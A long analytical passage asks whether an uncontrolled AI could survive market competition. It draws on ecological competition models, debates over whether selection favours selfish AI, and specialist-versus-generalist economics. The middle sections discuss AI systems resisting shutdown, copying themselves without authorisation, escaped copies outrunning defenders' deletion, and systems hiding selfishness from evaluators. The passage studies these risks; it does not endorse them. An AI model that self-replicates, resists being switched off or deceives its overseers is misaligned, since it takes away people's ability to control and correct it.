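| 0.7 | Coexistence at about 863 and 196 |
| 1 | First excludes second |
| 1.5 | Depends on starting numbers |

Coexistence stops when the coefficients reach 0.8. The weaker competitor can therefore survive while sharing some of its market with its rival, but only if it loses less to each copy of the rival than to each additional copy of itself.

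The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in either inequality. A system that can copy itself very quickly has no long-run advantage if its customers would support only a few copies. Fast copying affects how soon the outcome is reached and, when neither inequality holds, can determine which competitor gets established first.

### The lowest requirement wins

The Lotka-Volterra equations describe how much competitors harm each other but leave out what they compete for. David Tilman developed a theory that tracks the resource itself. A growing population uses up the resource until just enough is left for births to replace deaths. Tilman called this level R* (pronounced "R star"). When several species depend on one resource, the species with the lowest R* displaces the others, because it can keep growing at a resource level too low to sustain them.

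Suppose a population's growth rate per head is gR/(h + R), where R is the amount of the resource available, g is the highest possible growth rate and h is the amount of resource at which growth reaches half of g. If each member has a death rate of m, births balance deaths at

R* = mh / (g − m)

Suppose a slow species has g = 1 and h = 4, a fast one has g = 2 and h = 18, and both have a death rate of 0.2. The slow species has an R* of 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the fast species has an R* of 3.6 / 1.8 = 2. The fast species grows faster while the resource stays above 10, but the slow species eventually brings the resource down towards 1, where the fast species dies faster than it breeds.

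In a market, the price corresponds to the resource level. Producers enter while the price is above their break-even price, and their extra output pushes it down. The firm with the lowest break-even price can keep expanding after the price has become too low for everyone else. In the earlier example, the system with a break-even price of 10 cents could survive at a market price of 12 cents only until the rival with a break-even price of 8 cents arrived. Hardin found a version of this reasoning in an 1883 review by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who noted that when two merchants sell identical goods, the one who cuts his price attracts all the business.

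The match holds only if the cheaper firm can serve the whole market and buyers treat the two products as interchangeable. If buyers want 2,000 jobs done a day and the 8-cent rival has enough chips for only 1,000, the price can stay at 10 cents or more and both systems survive. Buyers may not treat the products as interchangeable when one seller's product is under control and the other's is not.

Suppose 1 of the rival's 8 cents pays for keeping it directable. A copy without that control could break even at 7 cents and would take the market if buyers saw no difference between the two. But if buyers expected the copy's failures to cost them 2 cents a job, they would treat its price as 9 cents and stay with the controlled system. The R* rule alone therefore supports neither side. The sceptics can use it only if they first show that the controlled system is cheaper once buyers count the losses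 they would bear themselves.

More than one competitor can survive when there is more than one resource. Tilman grew two kinds of algae that both need phosphate and silicate. One could survive on less phosphate and the other on less silicate, and they coexisted when each ran short of a different nutrient. An AI system with unusually low electricity costs might similarly survive alongside one that needs fewer chips, though the comparison is loose because firms, unlike algae, can sell one input and buy another. This trade tends to merge separate shortages into one total cost, which leaves fewer ways for a more expensive system to survive.

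### Entering when rare

Ecologists often predict the outcome of competition with an invasion test. They let the resident population settle at its normal level, introduce a very small number of newcomers, and work out whether the newcomers multiply or dwindle. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, newcomers of kind 2 grow at a rate per head of

r₂ × (1 − α₂₁K₁/K₂)

If the residents' carrying capacity is 1,000, the newcomers' is 800, and both competition coefficients are 1, the newcomers' initial per-capita growth rate is −0.25r₂, so they die out. If both coefficients are 0.5, the rate is 0.375r₂ and the newcomers spread. Two competitors coexist if each can invade when the other is resident.

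In economic terms, the test is whether a newcomer with a tiny share of the market could cover its costs at the price established firms have set. The 10-cent system passed this test when it arrived, but would have failed if it had arrived after the 8-cent rival set the price. A newcomer that passes can enter the market, but whether it stays also depends on who enters next.

Some newcomers fail the test but would do well if they were larger. A social network with ten members is useless to all of them, and a company that trains its own models has to pay for the first one before it sells anything. A backer with enough money can fund such a business until it is large enough to do well. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee survival, because a small population with a positive growth rate may still die out through bad luck. A power cut could wipe out an unconstrained system that began as one copy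 on one rented machine.

The test also holds the resident's behaviour fixed. Barnacles don't redesign themselves when a newcomer arrives, but a software company might cut its price or copy the newcomer's best feature within weeks.

### Differences that allow coexistence

Peter Chesson distinguished niche differences from differences in competitive ability. Niche differences make each competitor limit itself more than it limits the other, so whichever becomes rare faces somewhat less competition. Differences in competitive ability favour one competitor everywhere. The two can coexist only if their niche differences are large enough to make up for the difference in ability.

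For the Lotka-Volterra equations this can be made exact. Let ρ be the overlap between the two niches and f the ratio of competitive ability between population 1 and population 2:

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁)

f = (K₁/K₂) × √(α₂₁/α₁₂)

The two coexist if ρ < f < 1/ρ. In both worked cases, f is 1,000/800 = 1.25. When the coefficients are 0.5, the overlap ρ is 0.5, and both survive because f is between 0.5 and 2. When the coefficients are 1, the overlap is complete, and any difference in ability prevents coexistence.

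Making competitors more equal slows exclusion but does not prevent it. If both competition coefficients are 1 and the carrying capacities are 1,000 and 999 instead of 1,000 and 800, the second population still dies out, but much later. A niche difference, however, can protect a weaker competitor permanently.

The niche difference needed for coexistence grows quickly with the gap in ability. A competitor with ten times the ability of its rival will exclude it unless their niche overlap is less than 0.1. This supports the sceptics if the best controlled systems are far ahead of any unconstrained one, but it weakens their case if the unconstrained system is far ahead, because its rivals would then need almost entirely separate niches to survive.

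An unconstrained system with no advantage in ability would have to find customers or resources that its rivals leave alone. It might take jobs that commercial providers refuse on legal grounds, or run on remote solar power that nobody else wants. But criminals can also use a stolen model that follows their instructions for the illegal jobs, so the system may face controlled rivals even in an illegal market.

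### Where AI systems differ from species

Species inherit their traits from their parents and change slowly, whereas developers can copy an AI model exactly, redesign it between versions, or take an idea from a competitor. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, AI systems capable of evolving could also pass on acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for useful mutations. A competitive advantage may therefore last only months, and a losing model may survive by becoming very similar to the winner.

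Web browsers are a good example of competitive exclusion. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) recounts how Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, whose last version was issued in 2022. Exclusion eliminated the product but not its owner, and Microsoft then concentrated on Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. An unconstrained system has no owner who can switch it to a better design, so it would have to redesign itself or be displaced.

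Owners also decide which systems survive. They may keep one that loses money or withdraw one that could have been profitable, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In the equations, a population shrinks only through crowding, so these decisions must be added as an outside force.

Law can exclude a competitor that would otherwise win. A government could forbid banks to buy services from any system without a responsible owner, which would close that market to an unconstrained system however little it charged. The ban would apply to the banks, so nobody would need to find the system or switch it off. Laws can also protect competitors that would otherwise lose. Hardin cited patents, fair-trade laws and anti-monopoly laws as ways people restrain competition before it reaches its natural end.

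Finally, resources in an economy can be bought or made. A pond receives only so much phosphate, but a high price for chips gives somebody a reason to build another factory. Hardin's bank is helpful here as well. Without the confiscations, both depositors would get richer for ever, and the man on 2% would merely own a shrinking share of a growing total. A less efficient AI system might likewise keep running for a long time in an economy where computing power was growing quickly. It would get into trouble when growth slowed or when rivals bid up the price of what it needed. (A system might also change its surroundings so as to create its own niche, as beavers do.)

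Exclusion is therefore still a reasonable expectation where products are interchangeable and the cheaper producer can expand. The models do not support the stronger claim that an unconstrained system must lose in every market.

### Would natural selection favour selfish AI?

Competition decides which systems survive, and over many generations it can also change what systems are like. Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that it will make them selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, with or without selfish intent.

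Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI clearly satisfies all three, because there will be many different systems, developers base new ones on old ones, and successful designs attract more users and imitators.

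Selection then works through competition between the firms and governments that use AI. Hendrycks compares an agent told "never break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent may seldom break the law, but it can do so whenever that would be advantageous. Employers who use such agents outperform those who don't, so the looser instruction spreads. He expects firms to reduce supervision for the same reason, after months or years without needing to correct anything.

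The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions do very little to determine which traits will win. Dog breeding also meets them, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. At present, AI is domesticated in the way that dogs are, because people decide which systems to develop, copy and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild with other language models.

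They add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI to kill. The army would still control which of these systems had successors.

The Price equation, a general description of selection that Hendrycks cites in his own support, helps to locate the disagreement:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the strength of some trait in a system, such as resistance to being switched off, and w is the number of successors the system leaves. Bars mark averages, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right, a covariance, is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term is an average of the changes in the trait between each system and its successors, for instance through redesign.

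Imagine 100 systems, half of which resist being switched off. If owners make two successors of each compliant system and one of each resistant system, the next generation has 100 compliant and 50 resistant systems, so the resistant share falls from a half to a third. If each resistant system instead leaves three successors, because it wins more business or because attempts to delete it fail, and each compliant system still leaves two, the resistant share rises to 60%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. Hendrycks expects something like the second case, while Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect it as long as people do the selecting.

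Boudry and Friederich support their view with aviation and nuclear power, both of which became safer under commercial competition. Aviation is the weaker example because passengers die in plane crashes, which gives customers a strong reason to prefer safe airlines. Buyers of AI agents have much less reason to insist on safety when the failures mostly harm strangers. Nuclear power is a better example because its accidents harm people who never chose the supplier. Boudry and Friederich do say that their conclusion depends on consumer preferences, regulation and liability.

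Hendrycks could also reply that owners can select only on what they see. He notes that a product can spread by merely appearing useful. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would hide its selfishness if it understood how people were judging it, but they object that this explanation assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to produce. Their objection is fair against an evolutionary argument, but they accept that it doesn't rule out training producing a deceptive system in some other way.

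### When survival takes over from owners

The two sides agree about what would happen if people lost control of AI reproduction. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money could "go feral", like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. If the copies also varied, selection would favour traits that helped them survive. They write that this would be highly undesirable, for all the reasons Hendrycks gives.

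*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, draws the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from the open environment. The paper led to an exchange with Boudry in the summer of 2026 about how near the ecosystem scenario is.

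Boudry thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated the danger. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that AI systems had already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accepted that evolution had not caused this behaviour, but argued that the behaviour makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. They also argued that breeding itself can go wrong, because breeders have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures.

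Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that dog breeders also judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a dog breeder's rare failure injures a few people at most. He also argued that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because whether it is copied doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. Eric Drexler wrote in AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame* that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, while evolution acts on whole organisms that live or die. These are good reasons to doubt that present methods breed a survival instinct, but they wouldn't apply to a system whose behaviour affected how many copies of it existed.

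Self-copying alone isn't enough for that. The copies must differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and some of those differences must affect survival. They must also be able to get computing power without an owner's approval, and enough generations must pass before people can remove them.

Escaped AI could spread even if people kept some control over it. Suppose that each escaped copy makes one more copy a week, and defenders then delete 60% of all copies. The population shrinks by a fifth each week. But if one copy in a population of 1,001 differs slightly, so that defenders catch only 40% of its descendants, its line grows by a fifth each week on average. After 20 weeks, about 12 of the 1,000 ordinary copies remain, and the variant has about 38 descendants. The defenders could still win if they learned to catch more than half of the variant's copies each week. TechRadar's *Experts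 warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports the same concern about Müller and colleagues' scenario and compares it to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

This is why Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction. Boudry disagrees with them on other points but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators would first need a way to measure when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to require such controls.

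Hendrycks's argument also suggests how owners could lose control over selection while they can still turn their systems off. If firms that insist on obedient systems keep losing to firms that don't, the cautious owners go out of business and their preferences stop affecting which systems get copied. This can happen only if control is expensive and buyers bear little of the resulting harm. The remaining systems would still be constrained, because their owners could turn them off, but those owners would have a strong financial reason to leave them on.

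Selection by survival doesn't always favour destructive behaviour. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-replicating programs had to spend energy to compute, interact and reproduce. They settled into strategies that didn't destroy other programs, even when they had to earn their energy by solving tasks together. The programs benefited from sparing each other because they were partners. A feral AI system would benefit in a similar way from sparing people only if it needed something from them.

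An uncontrolled superintelligent AI would need at least chips and electricity. A copy running on a rented server would have to pay the bill, and if it couldn't, the hosting company would delete it, even if the company didn't know what it was.

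## Whether specialised systems would take the market

A system that supports itself by selling work needs jobs that no rival does more cheaply. The sceptics expect specialised AI to leave it without any, based on two separate claims. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, holds that a collection of AI services could deliver what people want from a superintelligence, so nobody needs a unified agent that directs itself. Hoel holds that specialists would beat a generalist at each job. Drexler's claim could be true even if Hoel's is false, for instance if one general model, working under instructions, supplied every service.

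### Drexler's services model

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started from the services AI companies already sold, such as translation, image recognition and search, each of which does a bounded task. He expected the range of such services to grow until it covered everything people can do, at a superintelligent level, and called the result "comprehensive AI services".

His route to that point doesn't require a machine that improves itself. If advances in AI can speed up any human task, they can speed up the tasks that make up AI research, such as searching for better training methods. Research then accelerates as separate tools do separate parts of it. One of the resulting services develops new services, which makes the collection as a whole general. When a customer wants something that no existing service does, the development service builds it.

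Drexler then argued that self-directed agents "offer no compelling value". Customers want specific jobs done, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and they care about quality, reliability and cost. No single job needs every competence. A unified agent would have to contain the same development machinery, but nobody could inspect it, and its builders would find it harder to test the parts separately or have independent systems check one another's work.

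He also expected cost-cutting to narrow each service. A component would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", because a developer optimising it for one task would remove computation spent on anything else.

A service in Drexler's sense can still know a great deal. He thought a translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, so long as it used that knowledge only to translate. His model therefore limits what a system does more than what it knows. It gives good support to the sceptics' premise that nobody will pay for a system they can't direct, but much less to their premise that specialists are cheaper.

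Drexler thought that somebody would build dangerous agents unless others stepped in, because enough people wanted to and superintelligent services would make it easier. He singled out agents told to maximise money as a particularly difficult problem.

### How far jobs can be divided

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler over several months and set out his doubts in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people at most difficult cognitive jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

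Ngo's example was the post he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how to divide that work between one service for understanding and another for writing. He also pointed out that people use mostly the same faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it may be cheaper to build those faculties once, in a single system that picks up new tasks without retraining.

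Human supervision also costs money. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company has a reason to do without the executive. Ngo expected the separate services to merge into one system at that point, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson recast the dispute as one about how lumpy tasks are, which economists have long studied. A task is lumpy if dividing it among several suppliers wastes a lot of effort. Firms face this question when they decide whether to make a part or buy it. They tend to make it themselves when it needs close coordination with their main decisions or when a contract for it would be hard to write, and otherwise they do better to buy. Marx and Engels expected a single monopolist to take over each industry. Most scholars no longer think unregulated firms would grow that large, and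 Hanson suspected that people who expect one giant AI are repeating the mistake.

Lumpiness could determine whether buyers choose specialised services or a unified system. Suppose that separate services do a job in ten steps, and that each of the nine handovers has a 1% chance of losing something essential. About 8.6% of jobs then fail. A two-step job has only one handover, so it fails 1% of the time. If a failed job simply has to be redone, a unified system that never loses anything and charges 5% more is cheaper overall for the ten-step job but more expensive for the two-step one.

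Checking takes time as well. Hanson quotes the blogger Peter McCluskey, who imagined people using AI services to cure cancer. Drexler would have them break the problem into narrower goals and check each one, which McCluskey thought might delay a cure by hours or by months. A delay of months would be a strong reason to hand the whole problem to an agent. Rohin Shah, another critic Hanson quotes, expected a single agent to outperform specialised systems on most tasks once somebody could build one, because systems trained as a whole had already beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language.

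Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems have much internal structure and that larger ones will need more. His comparison with firms may still underestimate how large an AI organisation could get. Firms stay small partly because managers can absorb only so much information and staff have interests of their own. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that digital agents can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of one model, which reduces conflicts between them. That would make it easier to keep work inside one organisation, but also to pass it between separate services.

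### What foundation models changed

When Drexler wrote his report, developers usually trained a new model for each new service. They now train one very large model, called a foundation model, on general data and adapt it to particular jobs. More than four years after the report came out, Matthew Barnett argued that this shift was the important thing it had missed.

Barnett illustrated the difference with invented figures. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies will automate them slowly. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten tasks cost only $1.009 trillion. Automation would then spread quickly, and very few firms could afford to supply the general model.

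He still expected specialised products, because large models are expensive to run. A company that has adapted a general model to one job will shrink the model as far as it can while keeping the work acceptable. A translation model might still work well after a lot of shrinking, whereas one that runs a company might benefit from as much breadth as possible.

Drexler has since accepted part of this. He had imagined specialised services running on specialised systems, and he acknowledges that a single technology turned out to translate, summarise and write code. He also thinks general agents may be easier to develop than he once thought. But he still knows of no persuasive argument that one powerful unified agent is worth more than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused agents.

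The change makes it easier to build cheap rivals to an unconstrained system. A competitor that wants to undercut the system at translation can now cut down a similar general model instead of starting from nothing.

However, companies also have a commercial reason to make AI systems more general. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a worry shared by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the essayist Gwern that people will find it too tempting to give specialised tools more general abilities, since a tool that can take on more tasks is more helpful. That worry now looks justified, as the best-known AI products are general assistants and their makers keep adding to what they can do. But those assistants take instructions, so their success isn't evidence that customers would want a general system that nobody controls.

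### The argument from neglected demand

The blog post *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (New Savanna, November 2025) reproduces a post on X in which Séb Krier of Google DeepMind argued that debates about AI neglect demand. Krier thought that people concentrate on research and ever larger models, and so imagine AI systems that do things for their own sake. In his view, the systems are "pulled and shaped by downstream demand, cost constraints, and efficiency needs". He therefore expected many specialised systems and models of different sizes, because those are profitable. He credited Drexler with anticipating much of this.

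*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Krier wrote with Tomašev and three others, appeared the following month and gives the economic case in more detail. It argues that a frontier model, one of the most capable available, is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, custom models might still be slightly cheaper. Since Krier worked on both pieces and both build on Drexler, they add detail to Drexler's case but not independent support.

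The paper also describes a danger that the sceptics' argument leaves out. Specialised agents can do things together that none of them can do alone. To produce a financial report, one agent might coordinate the work while others find company filings, extract the figures and run the analysis. A large network of such agents could gradually become generally intelligent, and people might not recognise it straight away. If nobody could direct the network as a whole, specialisation would have produced the kind of uncontrolled superintelligence that the sceptics expect it to keep out of the market.

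Krier's argument works best for systems that companies build to sell, and has much less force for one that runs on hijacked computers.

### The cost of being good at everything

Hoel made a stronger claim than Drexler or Krier. He argued that even a general intelligence that did reasonably well across a broad range of problems "would be outcompeted by specialists" that gave up some abilities to maximise others. He compared a superintelligence to an organism fitter than every other species in every environment. Such an organism would have to resist heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, hunt better than a pack of orcas and multiply faster than any microbe. He thought it could not exist, even though it is possible to define one.

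The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which Hoel's essay praises. Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so ranking minds on a single scale makes little sense. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Since engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, he expects an all-purpose mind to resemble a Swiss-army knife, which does many things passably and none of them very well. He adds that after 200 years of industry no single machine can match an average person at every physical task.

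These trade-offs are strict only when a design is already close to the best its budget allows. Until then, a better design can improve on an older one in every respect. Smartphones are general devices, but they displaced most pocket cameras, music players and satellite navigators because they did each job well enough and people were already carrying one. Photographers who need the best pictures still buy cameras. Whether a superintelligent system would be more like the knife or the phone depends on how much quality it gives up at each job and how much buyers would pay to get that quality back.

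A generalist can also use specialised tools, so it doesn't need to match a calculator at arithmetic if it can run one. And a system can outperform the best people at nearly all cognitive work even if some other machine beats it at each task. So Kelly's argument, even if it is right, bears on whether anyone would buy a superintelligence's work and doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible.

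Hoel has updated his essay since 2017. He stands by the principle but acknowledges that single systems now do very well across multiple tasks, and he expects to see human-level general AI in his lifetime.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Hoel drew part of his support from a mathematical result. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search algorithms, which look for a good option by trying options one after another. Let X be a finite set of options and Y a finite set of scores. A problem is a function f that assigns a score to each option. For any two algorithms a and b that never try the same option twice, and any number of trials m that the options allow,

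Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where d is any sequence of m scores, P is the probability that the algorithm gets exactly that sequence on problem f, and each sum runs over every possible function from X to Y. Both algorithms get every sequence equally often across the whole set of problems, so any measure of success based on the scores has the same average for both.

Suppose a prospector has two fields, and gold may be in both, in neither, only in the left, or only in the right. A first dig on the left finds gold in two of these four cases, and so does a first dig on the right, so neither choice is better on average. But if the local geology rules out the case where only the right field has gold, and the other three cases are equally likely, a first dig on the left succeeds two times in three and a first dig on the right only one time in three.

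The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, whereas an economy contains only some of them. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, explains that the theorem holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. For example, if the marks readers would give to every possible translation of a sentence were shuffled at random, a string of gibberish might get the top mark. For the theorem to hold, that problem would have to be as common as the original. Nobody pays to have such a problem solved, and Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

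The no-free-lunch theorems also depend on the sets being finite. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), there are no such theorems for functions of the real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases.

Real problems also have much in common. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) measures this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. Nearly all possible data have no pattern that a program could exploit. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of bits can be shortened by even 20 bits. Text, images and accounts do have such patterns, and the paper argues that the problems people care about share significant structure, which neural networks are well suited to learning.

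A generalist could therefore beat every specialist at every job that anyone pays for without violating the theorem, as long as it did worse on scrambled problems that never come up. The theorem does not favour specialists either, since they also do no better than random search when averaged over every possible problem.

It would be just as wrong to treat these limits as a proof that generalists win. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that he and Macready used the equal weighting as a tool and never claimed that the world is like that. But knowing that some problems are more common than others doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the actual mix. In symbols, its probability of achieving a result φ is

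Σ P(f) × P(φ | f, m, a)

where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. For AI in the economy, P(f) would describe the tasks that customers bring, and only observation can supply it.

An example from Wolpert shows how little the theorem settles on its own. Scientists often choose among learning methods by testing them on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. Averaged over all possible problems, keeping the one that does worst would work equally well. If a company applied this result directly to hiring, it would have no reason to prefer applicants who passed its test to those who failed.

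### When it pays to have a broad niche

In the 1960s, the ecologist Richard Levins developed a theory of when generalists do better than specialists. According to the theory, this depends on how much an organism's conditions differ and on the pattern in which they occur. In a fine-grained environment, an organism meets different conditions mixed together, as when a bird finds two kinds of seed on the same morning. In a coarse-grained environment, it meets them in long stretches, such as several wet years followed by several dry ones.

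The same reasoning applies to a firm that faces two kinds of demand, A and B, in equal amounts. Suppose a specialist in A doubles its capital in a year when all the demand is for A and loses 60% in a year when it is all for B, while a generalist grows by 10% in either. If every year brings an even mixture, the specialist grows faster, at 20% a year. If the two kinds of year alternate, after two years the specialist has 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times its original capital and the generalist has 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times.

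An owner with one specialist of each kind could do better than both. If the owner splits the money evenly between them at the start of each year, it grows by 20% whichever kind of year it is, reaching 1.44 times the original capital after two years. Levins found that a species can likewise do best as a mixture of specialised types. But a generalist that grew by 30% in either kind of year would beat all of these. That can happen when the two kinds of work are similar enough that being good at one barely reduces performance at the other.

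The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman applied Levins's theory to organisations in 1977. Specialised organisations get the most out of their present environment but risk its changing. Generalists accept lower returns in exchange for security and carry spare capacity that looks wasteful while conditions are stable. Hannan and Freeman also suggested that specialists could protect themselves by joining together and pooling resources, as the two firms with one owner do.

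Demand for AI changes fast, which on this theory should help generalists. But a large developer can retrain a specialised model, or move its chips to another one, much faster than most firms can replace their staff, so it can run a mixture of specialists cheaply. An unconstrained specialist would have no owner to fund it in a bad year and would have to rely on its savings. This suggests that if an unconstrained system has a place in the economy, it is more likely to be as a generalist.

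### How many tasks a specialist needs

A specialist has to recover its development cost before it saves anyone money. Suppose that a specialised model costs $2 million to develop and 6 cents a task to run, and that a general model does the task equally well for 10 cents. Over n tasks, the specialist is cheaper if

2,000,000 + 0.06n < 0.10n

which requires n to be more than 50 million. In a market of one million tasks, the specialist would cost $2.06 a task.

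Specialists therefore take the large, uniform markets and leave the generalist the many small ones, which may add up to a lot. Suppose ten kinds of task have a billion orders each and 10,000 kinds have a million each. Specialists would take the first ten kinds, and the generalist would keep the other 10 billion orders, half of the total.

The boundary moves quickly when the generalist's price changes.

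| Generalist's price per task | Tasks needed for the specialist to be cheaper |
|---|---|
| 20 cents | More than 14 million |
| 10 cents | More than 50 million |
| 8 cents | More than 100 million |
| 7 cents | More than 200 million |
| 6.1 cents | More than 2 billion |
| 6 cents or less | No number is enough |

If the generalist cuts its price by 30%, from 10 cents an order to 7, a specialist needs a market four times as large to be worth building. At 6.1 cents, even markets with a billion orders are too small. Developers have to allow for such price cuts before they start. With 60 million orders, a developer comes out $400,000 ahead if the generalist's price stays at 10 cents, but loses $200,000 if it drops to 8 cents halfway through.

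Cheaper computing also favours the generalist, even if it cuts both systems' running costs by the same proportion. If those costs halve, to 3 cents a task for the specialist and 5 for the generalist, the specialist's saving per task falls from 4 cents to 2, and it needs 100 million tasks instead of 50 million to recover the same $2 million.

Cheaper development has the opposite effect. If a company could adapt a foundation model to a job for $20,000, 500,000 tasks would be enough to justify a specialist at the original prices, and specialists would take all 10,000 small markets in the example. Cheaper development is the strongest economic reason to expect specialisation. Drexler's model also predicts it, because a service that builds other services would lower the cost of developing a specialist.

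Quality can outweigh all of this. Suppose a mistake costs the buyer $1, and the specialist errs on 5% of tasks and the generalist on 1%. Including mistakes, each then costs 11 cents a task, so the specialist never recovers its development cost. If the error rates are reversed, the specialist costs 7 cents a task and the generalist 15, and the specialist recovers its development cost after 25 million tasks.

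These thresholds apply to entering a market, and staying in one is easier. Once a developer has spent the $2 million, it should keep selling at any price above 6 cents. A generalist that cuts its price to 7 cents therefore keeps new specialists out of most markets but doesn't drive out the existing ones. An unconstrained general system could benefit in the same way if somebody else had paid for its training.

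The generalist in this example could equally be a controlled one, and companies already sell controlled general models. So an unconstrained system has to compete with other generalists even for the small markets that specialists can't reach. The sceptics' fourth premise therefore depends on controlled generalists as well as specialists, because specialists can't serve every market.

### General and specialised models on the same work

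Recent comparisons favour specialised systems most clearly on narrow tasks with fixed answers. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) tested a model fine-tuned (trained further) to sort documents into 51 subcategories. The model beat frontier models by 15 to 20 percentage points on the main benchmark and by 7.4 points on external real-world data. Fine-tuning helped mostly by teaching the model to use only the permitted labels. It improved on its base model by 29.2 points at keeping to the list of subcategories, and by 8.7 points at choosing the right category. GPT-5 produced labels that weren't on the list. A buyer could presumably fix part of that with a simple program that rejects such labels, which would narrow the specialised model's lead.

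The results in medicine are less convincing. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) reports 88.2% accuracy on standard medical benchmarks for a small model tuned for medicine, compared with about 24% for general Llama models. The Llama models are a weak baseline, so the gap doesn't show that the small model would beat a frontier one. The paper does compare costs with frontier models. Diagnosing 10,000 cases a year would cost $72 with its own agent, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper calls this difference material, but even the larger saving, $56 a year, would hardly pay for an hour of an engineer's time. At that saving per case, a developer would need about 357 million cases to recover $2 million. A hospital might still choose the small model because it could run on the hospital's own computers.

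Specialised training can even make a model worse at its specialism. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medical model, with its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. The general model did better on both, and the medical one was more overconfident about specialised terms. The general model had already learned the jargon, and the extra training had led the medical one to put too much weight on those terms. Both models had only about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the finding may not apply to larger models.

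General models also have large gaps in their abilities. *EngiWorld* (2026) gave general agents professional engineering tasks in six fields. In computer-aided design, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 45.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.6, and no other model scored above 26.2. In computer-aided manufacturing, no model scored above 12.5, and two scored zero. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score but cost nearly twice as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol. The study didn't test any specialised AI, but scores this low leave a lot of room for a specialised system to do better in manufacturing.

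The leading general models have different strengths too, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that none led at everything in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on a test of programming in large codebases, against 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was better at long professional tasks. A buyer could get the best available result on every task by using a router, a program that sends each job to the most suitable model, with only those two models. If each kind of work had its own best model, the router would have needed many more. This result fits a market with a few broad systems at the top better than Hoel's picture of a market full of specialists, though it leaves out small models that do one job cheaply.

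### What buyers choose

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that most uses of AI don't need maximum generality and that buyers should look for sufficient skill in their own field. It proposes choosing the model with the highest value of

P / (E + λC)

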